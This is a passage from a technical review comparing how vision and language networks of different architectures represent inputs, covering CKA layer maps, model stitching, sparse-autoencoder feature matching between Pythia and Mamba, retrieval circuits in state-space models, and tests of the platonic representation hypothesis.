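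The third explanation is that ViTs preserve location more clearly than ResNets. Even in the last block of a ViT, the vector for a patch in the middle of the picture was most similar to that same patch in the input. In a ResNet, the vector at a given position was similar to a much wider area of the input. This difference comes partly from how the networks classify, not only from attention. ResNets classify by averaging over all positions, and when Raghu and colleagues trained a ViT to do the same, it preserved location less clearly.

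This design choice also affects probes. Linear probes that read a single position identified the picture's class fairly well in the upper layers of a ResNet or a ViT that averages its patch vectors. They did poorly on the patch vectors of a standard ViT, which gathers that information in its CLS token. Someone who probed a standard ViT at the same position as a ResNet could wrongly conclude that the ViT lacked the concept.

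Several of these results predate null calibration and rely on CKA without a shuffled baseline: the layer maps, the comparison of local and global heads, the effect on similarity of removing skip connections, and the maps of location. The attention distances, the relative size of the skipped input and the probe results do not depend on CKA.

The missing baseline is probably not a serious problem for the layer maps. Raghu and colleagues used an estimator designed to remove the bias from having few inputs, and Gröger and colleagues found that their calibration closely matches existing corrections of this kind. Raghu and colleagues also showed all layer pairs instead of reporting only the best one.

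### Joining half of one network to half of another

Stitching tests whether these differences prevent one network from using another's activations. Bansal and colleagues only joined networks that had the same architecture.

Mai, Zhang and colleagues stitched together large transformers that differed in both training data and objective (*Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, 2026). They fed the output of DINOv2's lower layers into the upper layers of SigLIP 2, a model trained partly on captions, and tested the result on a difficult image classification task. When they joined the models at layer 2 and trained the connector directly on the task, accuracy was 25.1%, compared with 53.5% for a linear probe on SigLIP 2 alone.

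The low accuracy was largely due to how the connector was trained. When Mai and colleagues first trained it to reproduce SigLIP 2's final features and then trained it on the task, accuracy rose to 51.7%. It reached 71.8% when they joined the models at layer 22. The stitched models also outperformed controls in which the same connector was inserted into a single model, so the connector's capacity cannot explain the whole result. However, the connector was a small non-linear network, so this is a less strict test than stitching with a linear map.

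Their experiments also showed that a connector could reproduce the target's activations at the join almost exactly and still leave a large error in the final features, especially when the join was early. This is a problem for anyone hoping to carry over a steering vector. Mai and colleagues suggest that the later layers amplify small mismatches.

*ReStNet* (2025) stitched a convolutional network, ResNet-18, to Swin-Ti, a small transformer whose attention works within local windows, using CKA to choose where to join them. It reported high-performing hybrids, but the test used ImageNette, which has only ten easily distinguished classes, and the aim was to build networks that fit on small devices. *Deep Model Reassembly* (2022) likewise proposed building new networks from blocks of convolutional networks, transformers and other designs. Both projects show that hybrids are feasible, but neither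 was designed to measure how similarly the original networks represent images.

There is also evidence that a simple map can convert one vision model's output features into another's. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) used a single linear layer to convert various models' image features into those of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The converted features worked with CLIP's text encoder well enough to classify images without further training, sometimes more accurately than CLIP itself.

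A successful stitch can still overstate how similar two networks are. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) joined models that relied on different information in the images. Ordinary stitching showed considerable agreement between them, while stricter versions showed sharper drops. Mai and colleagues also cite the objection that stitching may succeed mainly because both networks group the inputs into similar clusters. If so, a stitched classifier could work well even if it lost finer distinctions.

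### Units that match across models

*Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid et al., 2023) looked for individual units that respond to the same thing in different networks. It compared five networks that analyse images (three ResNets and two transformers) using networks that generate images.

The search had four steps:

1. Generate 1,600 images and feed them to the other networks.
2. For each unit, record a map of where in each image it is active, and resize the maps so that they can be compared.
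3. Correlate every unit in the generator with every unit in another network, across all images and positions. Keep a pair only if each unit is among the other's five best matches.
4. Keep the generator units that have a partner in every network, and group those that represent the same concept.

About 50 concepts typically emerged. For pictures of people holding a fish, they included the head, hand, shirt and fish, along with contours and skin tone. Finding about 50 concepts is consistent with the 2018 finding that almost no individual neurons match between networks, because each network has thousands of units. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels in its last stage alone.

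Dravid and colleagues also used the matches to edit images. They specified a new pattern for some of the generator's matched units and searched for an input that produced it. This let them, for example, empty a glass of beer or shift an object sideways. These edits show that the units are connected to the concept in the generator, but they don't test whether the partner units have a similar effect in a ResNet or ViT.

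Because the method relies on correlation, it can also find misleading matches. One pair of units that seemed to represent a dog's tongue was active where a tongue would normally be, even in a picture where none was visible. The method also failed on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) has since matched units between diffusion transformers and CLIP-style vision transformers at several sizes, but those matches do not involve convolutional networks.

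### Training objective or architecture?

Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models, 24 convolutional and 40 transformers. Thirty were trained with labels, 20 without labels and 14 on captioned pictures. The study computed CKA between the models on 23 datasets, including everyday photographs, satellite images and medical scans.

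Ciernik and colleagues mainly tested whether the models that are most alike on one dataset are also most alike on another. For each pair of datasets, they correlated the similarity scores of all the model pairs. The average correlation was 0.756, so the ranking of model pairs was fairly stable. It was most stable among models trained without labels and least stable between models trained on labels and models trained on captions. Stability did not differ significantly between convolutional networks and transformers, although it was slightly lower for pairs that mixed the two designs than for pairs of the same design.

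This measure shows how consistent the similarities between models are across datasets, not how high they are. Suppose three pairs of models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 for similarity on photographs but 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on medical scans. The correlation is 1, even though every pair is much less similar on the scans. A plot that placed similar models close together gives more direct evidence on the level of similarity. Models trained on captions, and most of those trained without labels, formed clear clusters, but models did not obviously group by architecture.

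To control for architecture, Ciernik and colleagues chose a ResNet-50 and a large ViT for each of the three objectives and compared these six models with the rest. The patterns again followed the objective, but the training data still differed between objectives. Only caption-trained models used the largest datasets, and none of them used ImageNet. In a separate test with four convolutional architectures, switching the training data from ImageNet to pictures of places noticeably changed the consistency. The objective is therefore the most likely main cause, but some of its apparent effect may come from the data.

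Sirikova and Chan (2026), in *The Triangle of Similarity*, concluded instead that architecture is the main predictor of similarity. In their comparison, transformers with quite different objectives clustered tightly and had low similarity to convolutional networks. But their convolutional networks were all ResNets, some with random weights or trained on much smaller images, and they measured similarity with uncalibrated CKA and Procrustes. Ciernik and colleagues' larger and more varied set is better evidence about which factor matters more.

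### When the training data are the same

Architecture still has a clear effect when the training data do not vary. *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 models from six families, all trained on ImageNet. Ordinary convolutional networks and ViTs each made up two families, one trained with labels and one without. ConvNeXt and Swin models, trained with labels, made up the other two. For each similarity score, the study subtracted the average similarity between families from the average within a family, then divided the difference by the typical spread of the scores. A result above 2 conventionally counts as strong separation.

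| Score | What it allows | Gap | Chance that a same-family pair scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of distances between images | No fitted map | 3.95 | 93% |
| Procrustes | Rotation | 3.03 | 90% |
| Linear prediction | Any linear map | 2.02 | 81% |

The families remained distinguishable on every score, but the gap was about half as large when any linear map was allowed. Part of the gap therefore seems to come from how the families stretch and orient similar information. These averages include differences between training with and without labels, so they don't isolate architecture completely. They also don't show how large the differences are in absolute terms, because even a small gap stands out if scores within each family vary little.

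The best evidence with both data and objective held fixed comes from comparing ConvNeXt with ViT on ImageNet and the ResNets with the ViTs on JFT-300M. In both cases, the order of processing is largely the same across architectures, and much of the similarity in the lower and middle layers probably remains too. Exact distances, the best layer to probe and the role of each position are less likely to carry over. The linear-prediction results make it plausible that a fitted map could transfer some probes, but Wu and colleagues did not test whether such a map preserves the low-variance directions that a particular probe might need.

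## Do recurrent and attention language models represent text alike?

Recurrent and attention language models of similar size learn many of the same features from the same text. On average, a transformer's features match those of a recurrent model almost as well as they match those of a second transformer with different random starting weights. But the closest matches are mostly between simple features, such as those for a single word. The two kinds of model differ more in how they retrieve information from earlier in a text.

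*Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar result in an early comparison of ELMo, a language model with an older recurrent design, and transformers such as BERT and GPT-2. CKA was fairly high between the designs, especially in the lower layers, although individual neurons rarely matched. The training objective also mattered, since a transformer trained with ELMo's objective resembled the ELMo models and GPT more than it resembled BERT, which learns to fill in missing words. However, the CKA scores had no shuffled baseline, and the models were trained on different text, so the study could not isolate the effect of architecture.

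### Matching features between Pythia and Mamba

Wang and colleagues controlled for more of these differences. They compared Pythia-160M, a transformer with 12 layers, with Mamba-130M, a state-space model with 24. Both models learned from the Pile, a large collection of text, and they divide text into the same tokens. The comparison had three steps:

1. Train an SAE on the residual stream after every layer of both models, giving 12 dictionaries for Pythia and 24 for Mamba.
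2. Run both models on the same million tokens of web text and record how active each feature is on each token.
3. For each Pythia feature, compute its correlation with every Mamba feature and keep the highest.

In symbols, the score of Pythia feature i is

ρ_i = max over j of corr(p_i, m_j)

where p_i lists the activations of that feature on the million tokens and m_j lists those of Mamba feature j. Wang and colleagues then repeated the search with two other sets of features in place of Mamba's.

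| Where the search for a match took place | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 0.74 |
| A second Pythia-160M with a different random seed | 0.76 |
| A second set of SAEs for the same Pythia-160M | 0.81 |

The average of 0.74 is hard to interpret without the other two rows. SAE training is partly random, so even two SAEs trained on the same activations reach only 0.81. (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a much worse case, in which two SAEs shared only 30% of their features.) The second Pythia adds differences in starting weights and training data order, which lower the average to 0.76. Mamba adds a different architecture, and the average falls by only another 0.02. Most of the gap between 0.74 and 1 therefore comes from randomness in training.

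An average can hide large differences between individual features, so Wang and colleagues also subtracted each feature's score in the second Pythia from its score in Mamba. The difference was close to zero for more than 60% of features and between −0.22 and 0.14 for 90%. A minority of features therefore match considerably worse in Mamba.

The comparison slightly favours Mamba because it has twice as many layers, and so about 590,000 candidate features, compared with 295,000 in the second Pythia. The best match tends to be closer when there are more candidates, so changing the architecture may reduce the match by somewhat more than 0.02.

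The same search among individual neurons found almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba. The usual explanation is that a neuron often responds to a largely arbitrary mix of unrelated things. One model might have a neuron for both French text and dates, while the other has one for French text and computer code. Neither neuron would have a good match, even though both models represent French. An SAE is meant to separate such mixtures, so it can find a shared French feature. Mamba also has no direct counterpart to a transformer's MLP neurons, so Wang and colleagues used activations from its gating mechanism instead.

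### Simple features match best

More than 30% of Pythia's features had a correlation above 0.95 with some Mamba feature. When Wang and colleagues inspected pairs with correlations close to 1, they typically found features for a single token, such as a particular word, prefix or punctuation mark.

To check this pattern on a larger scale, they gave GPT-4o the ten passages that activated each feature most strongly and asked it to rate the feature's complexity. A feature for an opening bracket would score 1, one for return statements in code 4, and one for feelings of togetherness 5. Simpler features tended to have better matches. More complex features mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and features with correlations below about 0.2 rarely had a clear meaning.

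A moderate correlation can still indicate a shared concept. Suppose two features are active on the same 4 tokens out of 100, one with strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the other with strengths 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their correlation is only 0.66, even though they mark the concept in exactly the same places. Single-token features have less room to differ in strength like this. Complex features also matched less well between the two Pythias, so architecture is not the main reason for their lower scores.

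The near-perfect matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because both models receive the same tokens. Features that merely identify the current token will match even if the models have little else in common. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained SAEs on a small Pythia model with random weights and found that their features were slightly similar to those of the trained model. It also cites Heap and colleagues, who found that SAEs trained on random transformers produce interpretable features, mostly for single tokens.

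Comparing Mamba with a second Pythia does not solve this problem, because a feature for the word "the" scores close to 1 in both comparisons. The difference is close to zero whether or not the match reflects anything the models learned. The complex features are more informative, and a baseline with untrained models would show how much of the 0.74 score comes from the input alone.

Matching features tend to appear at the same relative depth. For example, a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 is most likely to match one around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. The correspondence is looser near the input, where Mamba's first five layers mostly match Pythia's first two. Mamba seems to devote a larger share of its layers to simple features.

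Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with RWKV-169M, a recurrent model with a different design, and found similar but slightly lower correlations. They suggest SAE training may explain the difference. The result is therefore not limited to Mamba, although they tested only one transformer, Pythia.

### A search for features that only Mamba has

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, set out to find features that exist in Mamba but not in a transformer. They compared the middle layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. Their score, the Jaccard similarity, ignores the strength of the activations:

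J = (tokens on which both features are active) / (tokens on which at least one is active)

Nagaraj and colleagues found the most similar of 32,768 Pythia features for each of 12,288 Mamba features. They classified 12,285 of the Mamba features as aligned and three as diverging. One of the three responded to the "External links" heading near the end of Wikipedia articles, and another to slashes in web addresses. The third responded to times in tables, slashes, hyphens and capital letters in foreign words, whereas its closest match in Pythia responded only to the line break after a time in a table. The researchers suggest that Mamba uses some features as landmarks for resetting its state, and that its limited memory forces it to combine unrelated formatting details.

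Neither the near-total alignment nor the explanation for the exceptions is well supported. Nagaraj and colleagues counted features as aligned if their similarity was above 0.35, a threshold they chose after seeing the scores, and no feature scored above 0.42. If two features are active equally often, a similarity of 0.35 means each is inactive on nearly half of the tokens that activate the other.

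The study also doesn't report what similarity to expect by chance, which depends heavily on how often features are active. If two unrelated features are each active on a share p of tokens, their expected similarity is about p/(2 − p), which is 0.005 when p is 1% but 0.33 when p is half. Almost every feature scored between 0.35 and 0.42, a suspiciously narrow range given that the correlations in Wang and colleagues' study ranged from below 0.2 to nearly 1. The scores may largely reflect something most features had in common, such as how often they were active.

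Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that the unequal dictionaries are a serious confound. The larger Pythia dictionary gives each Mamba feature more chances of a good match, which could exaggerate the alignment. A dictionary as small as Mamba's may have to combine unrelated concepts regardless of architecture, which could explain the mixed feature. The models also differ in size, with 6 layers in Pythia-70M and 24 in Mamba-130M. Wang and colleagues used dictionaries of equal size and two baselines, so their study gives much better evidence of how many features the architectures share.

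### How the models recall an earlier word

Two models could have the same features but compute them differently. A recurrent layer seems to work very differently from attention, but the formulas are closer than they look. Replacing s_(t−1) in the state equation with its own formula, and repeating this back to the first token, gives

y_t = Σ_(j≤t) C_t (A_t A_(t−1) ⋯ A_(j+1)) B_j x_j

with subscripts because A, B and C vary from token to token in Mamba. The output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, as in attention. But here an earlier token can fade as the A's multiply, whereas in attention its weight depends on how well its key matches the current token's query, and nothing has to decay in between. This form lets researchers draw attention-like maps for Mamba and look for familiar mechanisms.

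The best-known such mechanism is induction, which lets a model continue a repeated sequence. For example, after "Mrs Dalloway … Mrs", the model predicts "Dalloway". In a transformer, one attention head first copies information about "Mrs" to the position of "Dalloway". At the second "Mrs", another head uses that information to find the word that followed the first "Mrs" and copies it.

Wang and colleagues found a similar two-step process in Mamba by replacing selected activations with ones from a prompt that contained a different word. Replacing the state in layer 17 lowered the score for the correct word by 8 to 10 points, while replacing it in any other layer lowered the score by no more than about 2. A short convolution in layer 17, which mixes each token with the few tokens before it, combines the first word with the second. The result enters the recurrent state, and the model reads it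 out when the first word appears again.

The main difference is that Mamba combines the two words at the token after the second one, one position later than a transformer does. Someone who looks for information about "Dalloway" entering Mamba's state at the word itself could therefore miss it. Wang and colleagues do not know why Mamba combines the words later.

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) found the same shift in a larger model, Mamba-370M. Each prompt named three people, then said that two of them gave something to someone, and the model had to complete the sentence with the third name. Layer 39 of 48 was critical, and its convolution moved information about each name one position forward.

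To see which layers needed to pass information between tokens, the researchers blocked this transfer in every layer, then restored it one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. The restored layers always included 15 and 39. The model also represented the names linearly: subtracting the average activation for one name and adding that for another changed its answer as intended more than 95% of the time. This worked best when both averages came from first mentions, so the model seems to represent a repeated name differently.

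The shift appears even in tiny models trained on a single artificial task. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used sequences such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 C", where the correct continuation is 3. They changed the relevant letter, so that the models no longer answered correctly, and then restored the original activations at one position after the first layer. In the attention model, restoring them at the number after that letter brought the probability of the right answer back to 100%. In Mamba this hardly helped, but restoring them at the final letter fully restored performance, because Mamba had already done the retrieval within its first layer.

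In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some extent, the convolution inside that layer carried information about a letter to the *next* letter, one position after the number. Without a working convolution, Mamba could not learn the task at all.

On a harder task, where related items could be various distances apart, Mamba still learned well without convolutions, using a two-layer mechanism much like the attention model's. The mechanism a model learns therefore depends on its smaller components and the task, as well as on whether it uses attention.

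### Retrieval in models with billions of parameters

In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) looked for shared mechanisms in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by studying how they answer MMLU, a multiple-choice test in which the model gives the letter of the right option. In the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, a "gather" head collects the content of each option at the line break that ends it. An "aggregate" head in the next layer then compares these summaries and retrieves the right one. In a version of Llama with its upper layers removed, disabling either head reduced accuracy from 66% to about 25%, the level of guessing.

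Bick and colleagues found the same two steps in two state-space models, Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B. Llamba is weak evidence of convergence because its developers trained it to imitate Llama. Falcon-Mamba was trained independently, yet its critical layers (35 and 36 of 64) are at about the same relative depth as Llama's (16 and 17 of 32).

The state-space versions were less precise. Their gather heads often picked up text from outside an option, and their aggregate heads spread their weights over neighbouring tokens. The truncated Llama needed one aggregate head to reach 98% of its original MMLU score, whereas Llamba needed two to reach 95% and Falcon-Mamba four to reach 86%.

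Another experiment showed that this difference was concentrated in a few layers. Bick and colleagues separately trained a state-space layer to imitate each of Llama's layers, then assembled them into a model. It scored 33% on MMLU, compared with 67% for Llama. Restoring Llama's original layer 17 raised the score to 50%, while restoring most other layers individually had little effect or lowered it.

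Bick and colleagues' results differ from those of Arora and colleagues, who emphasised that most state-space models retrieve information directly in one layer. Bick and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the use of very shallow models and artificial tasks. Both accounts can be right if the training task influences the mechanism, as Arora and colleagues' own experiments suggest. The larger models are a better guide to what happens in a practical language model.

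### Where the representations differ

State-space models' weaker retrieval also affects what a probe can read. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 attention, recurrent and hybrid models. One test gave each model 35 key-value pairs, then asked for one of the values. A linear probe on the last token's activations had to identify which of 11 possible positions the requested pair had occupied, so guessing would give 9% accuracy.

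At the best layer, probes averaged 94% for transformers, 65% for recurrent models and 99% for hybrids. The gap between transformers and recurrent models was largest for pairs in the middle of the list, where transformers averaged 88% and recurrent models 41%. It also appeared between models that shared their training text and tokenizer, with 99.8% for the transformer Pythia-2.8B and 70.7% for the recurrent Mamba-2.8B. The probes read only each layer's output, so the recurrent state may still have held the missing information.

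Hoang and colleagues also measured the diversity of a text's token vectors, meaning how many directions they spread across. On average, transformers kept 87% of their peak diversity at the final layer and recurrent models kept 55%, but the recurrent models ranged from 30% in one Mamba model to 93% in DeltaNet. When they replaced many of the trained weights with random ones, the recurrent models ended with more diversity than the transformers. Recurrence alone therefore does not make token vectors more alike, and the loss of diversity in models such as Mamba depends on what they learned.

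Similar-looking activations can also have different causes. Transformers often direct a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, because attention weights must add up to 1 and a head must put that weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) examines a similar pattern in Mamba. Mamba's step size Δ, which controls how strongly a token overwrites the state, is unusually large at the start of a text and at line breaks. But the step sizes don't have to add up to a fixed total, so the transformer explanation does not apply.

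In Mamba-2, a later version, the activations did not reveal which parts of the model were responsible. Jiang and Zhang disabled the heads whose Δ responded specifically to the start of a text, and the model's predictions just after that point became much worse. Disabling another set, which shared only 13 of 254 heads with the first, harmed the predictions at least as much. Heads with similar activations could also have different effects. Finding a familiar activation pattern in a new architecture is therefore not enough to conclude that the corresponding components do the same job.

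Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* that factual knowledge depends on fewer directions in Mamba than in a transformer. They disabled the parts of Mamba-130M's activations that vary most with Δ and measured perplexity, which rises as a model assigns the right answer a lower probability. On questions about capital cities, Mamba's perplexity rose from 40 to 231, while a GPT-2 model's fell from 121 to 79 after a similar intervention. However, their criteria selected 668 of Mamba's 768 subspaces, so severe damage is unsurprising. GPT-2 also has no Δ, so an equivalent intervention is hard to define.

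### What the models have in common besides text

Pythia, Mamba and RWKV share a training objective as well as training text. They all learn to predict the next token, which rewards them for tracking the same words, topics and grammatical patterns. In the ELMo comparison, models with different objectives were less alike, so the shared objective probably explains some of the similarity. The models in the two SAE comparisons are also very small by current standards, with 70 to 169 million parameters. Larger models may have more of the complex features that matched less well. Bick and colleagues' results suggest that some mechanisms are still shared at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but they did not compare features.

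All these models also have a residual stream, and both SAE comparisons used activations from it. In each model, the stream starts with a vector for the current token and ends with a vector the model uses to predict the next token. These shared endpoints encourage similar features, particularly near the input. Neither comparison included the recurrent state, where Mamba differs most from a transformer. A high match in the residual stream therefore doesn't show whether the state stores information in a form familiar to people who work with transformers.

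## Are capable networks converging on one representation?

Capable vision and language models are more alike than weak ones in how they group inputs broadly, but probably not in the exact distances between inputs or in fine distinctions. The evidence therefore supports only a weaker form of the platonic representation hypothesis. Most of it comes from comparing transformers with other transformers, so we can't conclude much from it about whether different architectures converge.

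### The hypothesis and its first tests

Huh and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in May 2024 and named it after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects on a wall. Images and text are like the shadows, and the world that produces them is like the objects. According to the hypothesis, networks capture more of that world's statistics as they grow and learn from more varied data, and so come to represent it in the same way regardless of the kind of data they learned from.

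This hypothesis goes further than what Bansal and colleagues called the Anna Karenina scenario, in which all successful networks are alike, as happy families are in Tolstoy's novel. Huh and colleagues add that the networks share a statistical model of reality. Networks could become alike without modelling reality, for instance if they all absorbed the same quirks of internet data. The hypothesis also predicts that networks become more similar as they become more capable.

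Huh and colleagues tested this within vision by comparing 78 models. They ran each model on 19 image classification tasks and counted a task as solved if the model came within 80% of the best result. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and computed the average mKNN within each group, using 1,000 photographs of places. The models that solved the most tasks had the most similar representations.

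The cause of this is unclear because capability, architecture and training data all varied together. Sixty-one of the models were ResNets, and 49 of those were small networks that differed mainly in their training images, many of which were synthetic. The other 17 were vision transformers, most of them trained on large collections of photographs. The strongest group therefore probably consisted mostly of transformers trained on real photographs, and their shared architecture and similar training data could be enough to explain why they were alike.

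The better-known experiment gave vision models 1,024 Wikipedia images and language models the captions, then used mKNN to measure how much the models' nearest neighbours overlapped. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its representations matched those of the vision models. The match was closest for CLIP, which had been trained with captions, and weakened when CLIP was trained further on image labels. Language models that more closely matched DINOv2, another vision model, also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

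Any agreement between a model trained only on text and a vision model is striking, but the agreement here was limited. The highest score was about 0.16, so the models shared on average 1.6 of each input's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between this score and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference. The result also depended on averaging the activations over all of a caption's tokens, because the last token alone gave no strong signal.

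### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues offer three arguments for convergence. One, the multitask scaling hypothesis, is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. A network that only has to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones can represent them in many ways, and each added task rules some of these out. Predicting the next word of any text on the internet amounts to a very large number of tasks.

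According to the capacity hypothesis, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Two small networks may learn different approximations of it because neither can express it exactly, but two large ones can both learn it, even if their architectures differ.

However, a large network can also fit the same data in many needlessly complicated ways. The simplicity bias hypothesis is that deep networks nevertheless tend to find simple solutions, and that this tendency strengthens as networks get larger.

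Tasks constrain a network's outputs and not its hidden activations, which weakens the argument from tasks. Braun and colleagues showed with their elephant example that a network can rearrange its hidden vectors almost arbitrarily without changing any answer. If networks converge, then, simplicity bias or some similar pressure must be much of the reason. But what counts as simple may depend on the architecture. A convolutional network may detect a pattern with one small filter where a transformer needs several steps, while a transformer may need fewer steps to compare opposite corners of a picture. The three arguments make convergence plausible for networks of one design but leave more doubt about networks of different designs.

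### How co-occurrence could produce a shared geometry

Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which convergence follows mathematically. The world is a sequence of separate events, and each event has exactly one image and exactly one caption. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations. Some pairs come from nearby moments and others from random ones, and the network learns vectors f whose dot products indicate which kind a pair is. With unlimited data and perfect training, the result is

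f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities, and c is a constant. The logarithm is called the pointwise mutual information (PMI). Suppose beaches make up 1% of observations and surfboards 0.1%. If they were unrelated, the pair would have a probability of 0.001%. If its actual probability is 0.05%, the two occur together 50 times as often as chance predicts, and their PMI is log 50, or about 3.9.

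Since every image in this world corresponds to exactly one caption, two captions occur together exactly as often as the two matching images. The table of PMI values is therefore the same for both, and a vision network and a language network learn the same dot products, apart from the constant. The constant also drops out of the distances, because

‖f(a) − f(b)‖² = f(a)·f(a) + f(b)·f(b) − 2 f(a)·f(b)

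and c appears once in each of the first two terms and twice in the last. All distances then agree, which is a much stronger result than the neighbour agreement in the experiments.

The proof by Huh and colleagues depends on assumptions that real networks and data don't meet. Dot products can reproduce the PMI table exactly only if the world is "smooth" enough, which in the proof means that all pairs of different events have nearly the same PMI, within a tolerance that shrinks as the number of events grows. They acknowledge that this condition is strict, but it is only a sufficient one, and an approximate fit may be enough for convergence.

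The networks must also share an objective. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves, for a simplified model, that learners with different contrastive objectives come to agree on the order of distances between inputs but not on the distances, because each learns a different increasing function of the same relation. For example, the distances between two pairs of inputs might be 1 and 2 in one network and 1 and 4 in the other. Experiments within the simplified model confirmed the main predictions, but several predictions failed on trained networks that did not meet the theorems' conditions.

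Huh and colleagues found some support for the derivation in colours. They counted which colours occurred within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and separately measured the distances between language models' vectors for 20 colour words. Both methods roughly recovered which colours people perceive as similar. But colours are a favourable case, because a colour word corresponds unusually closely to a patch of that colour.

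Most images and sentences don't correspond like this. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, and that no picture easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that how far the representations of two kinds of data can converge may be limited by how much information the data share. In line with this, agreement between vision and language models rose as captions became more detailed.

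"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" acknowledges that robotics does not yet show this convergence and that systems built for one narrow purpose may never show it. Some of the observed similarity could also arise because AI researchers tend to build systems that imitate human reasoning and run well on the available hardware.

### Does the trend survive calibration?

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of images and captions with 12 language models and 17 vision models, or 204 model pairs. The table shows how strongly the scores correlated with the language models' capability before and after null calibration.

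| Similarity score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs. These numbers describe the trend with capability, not the level of similarity. After calibration, all 204 pairs of vision and language models remained more similar than chance by both CKA and mKNN. Calibration mostly removes the evidence that overall similarity grows with capability, though a correlation of 0.45 is still moderate. The models matched on which inputs were neighbours but not on how far apart those neighbours were, since a version of CKA sensitive to exact distances between close inputs showed no alignment after calibration.

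Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the platonic hypothesis, since agreement on neighbours is a weaker requirement. Video models showed the same contrast between the two kinds of score, although smaller video models agreed less with language models of any size.

Calibration may have removed too much in this case. *From Plato to Aristotle* points out that the threshold for the best-matching pair of layers rises with the number of directions the activations effectively use, which tends to be larger in bigger models. For example, if raw CKA rises from 0.60 for a small model to 0.65 for a large one while the threshold rises from 0.30 to 0.50, the calibrated score falls from 0.30/0.70 ≈ 0.43 to 0.15/0.50 = 0.30. The threshold may also come from different layers than the real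 score, since the shuffled maximum can occur at any pair of layers.

Something similar happened with the original LLaMA models, where calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. Properties of the individual models were enough to predict the drop. The trend in calibrated CKA kept the same direction when the comparison used a fixed layer, either halfway through the network or at the end. It is therefore still unclear whether overall geometry converges, while the evidence for neighbour agreement is much firmer.

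### Agreement on links and agreement on distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the contrast between local and global similarity is misleading. mKNN measures only which inputs are close, whereas CKA also depends on how close they are, so the two scores differ in strictness as well as in scale. To separate these two differences, the paper introduces a global score that does not depend on distances.

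Their score uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. On the same 204 pairs, it rose with capability even after calibration. It also ranked the pairs almost exactly as mKNN did, with a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. conclude that global structure converges too, as long as it is compared by which inputs are linked.

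They then required the distances to match as well. Each link or neighbour that two networks shared received the weight

w = exp(−|log d_X − log d_Y| / τ)

where d_X and d_Y are its lengths in the two networks, after adjusting for overall scale, and a smaller τ is stricter. (This τ has nothing to do with the calibration threshold.) The table shows how much of the original score remained, along with the weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10%.

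| τ | Weight at a 10% difference | mKNN remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

At τ = 0.01, even a 1% difference in length reduces a link's weight to 0.37, so the fall to about 5% is less dramatic than it seems. The scores at τ = 1 and τ = 0.1 are roughly what differences of 10 to 20% would produce, so shared neighbours tend to be at similar but not equal distances in both networks. More importantly, the trend with capability weakened as the distances had to match more closely. More capable models agree more on links, but there is less evidence that they also agree more on distances.

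The claim about global structure is doubtful, because the tree score largely measures the same thing as mKNN. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. According to *From Plato to Aristotle*, these links make up about 88% of those the vision and language models share. The other shared links are more numerous than chance would predict, but their number has no established trend with model size. For example, pictures of dogs and boats might form two separate groups. If two networks had nearly all the same links within the groups, their trees would be almost identical even if they connected the groups in completely different ways.

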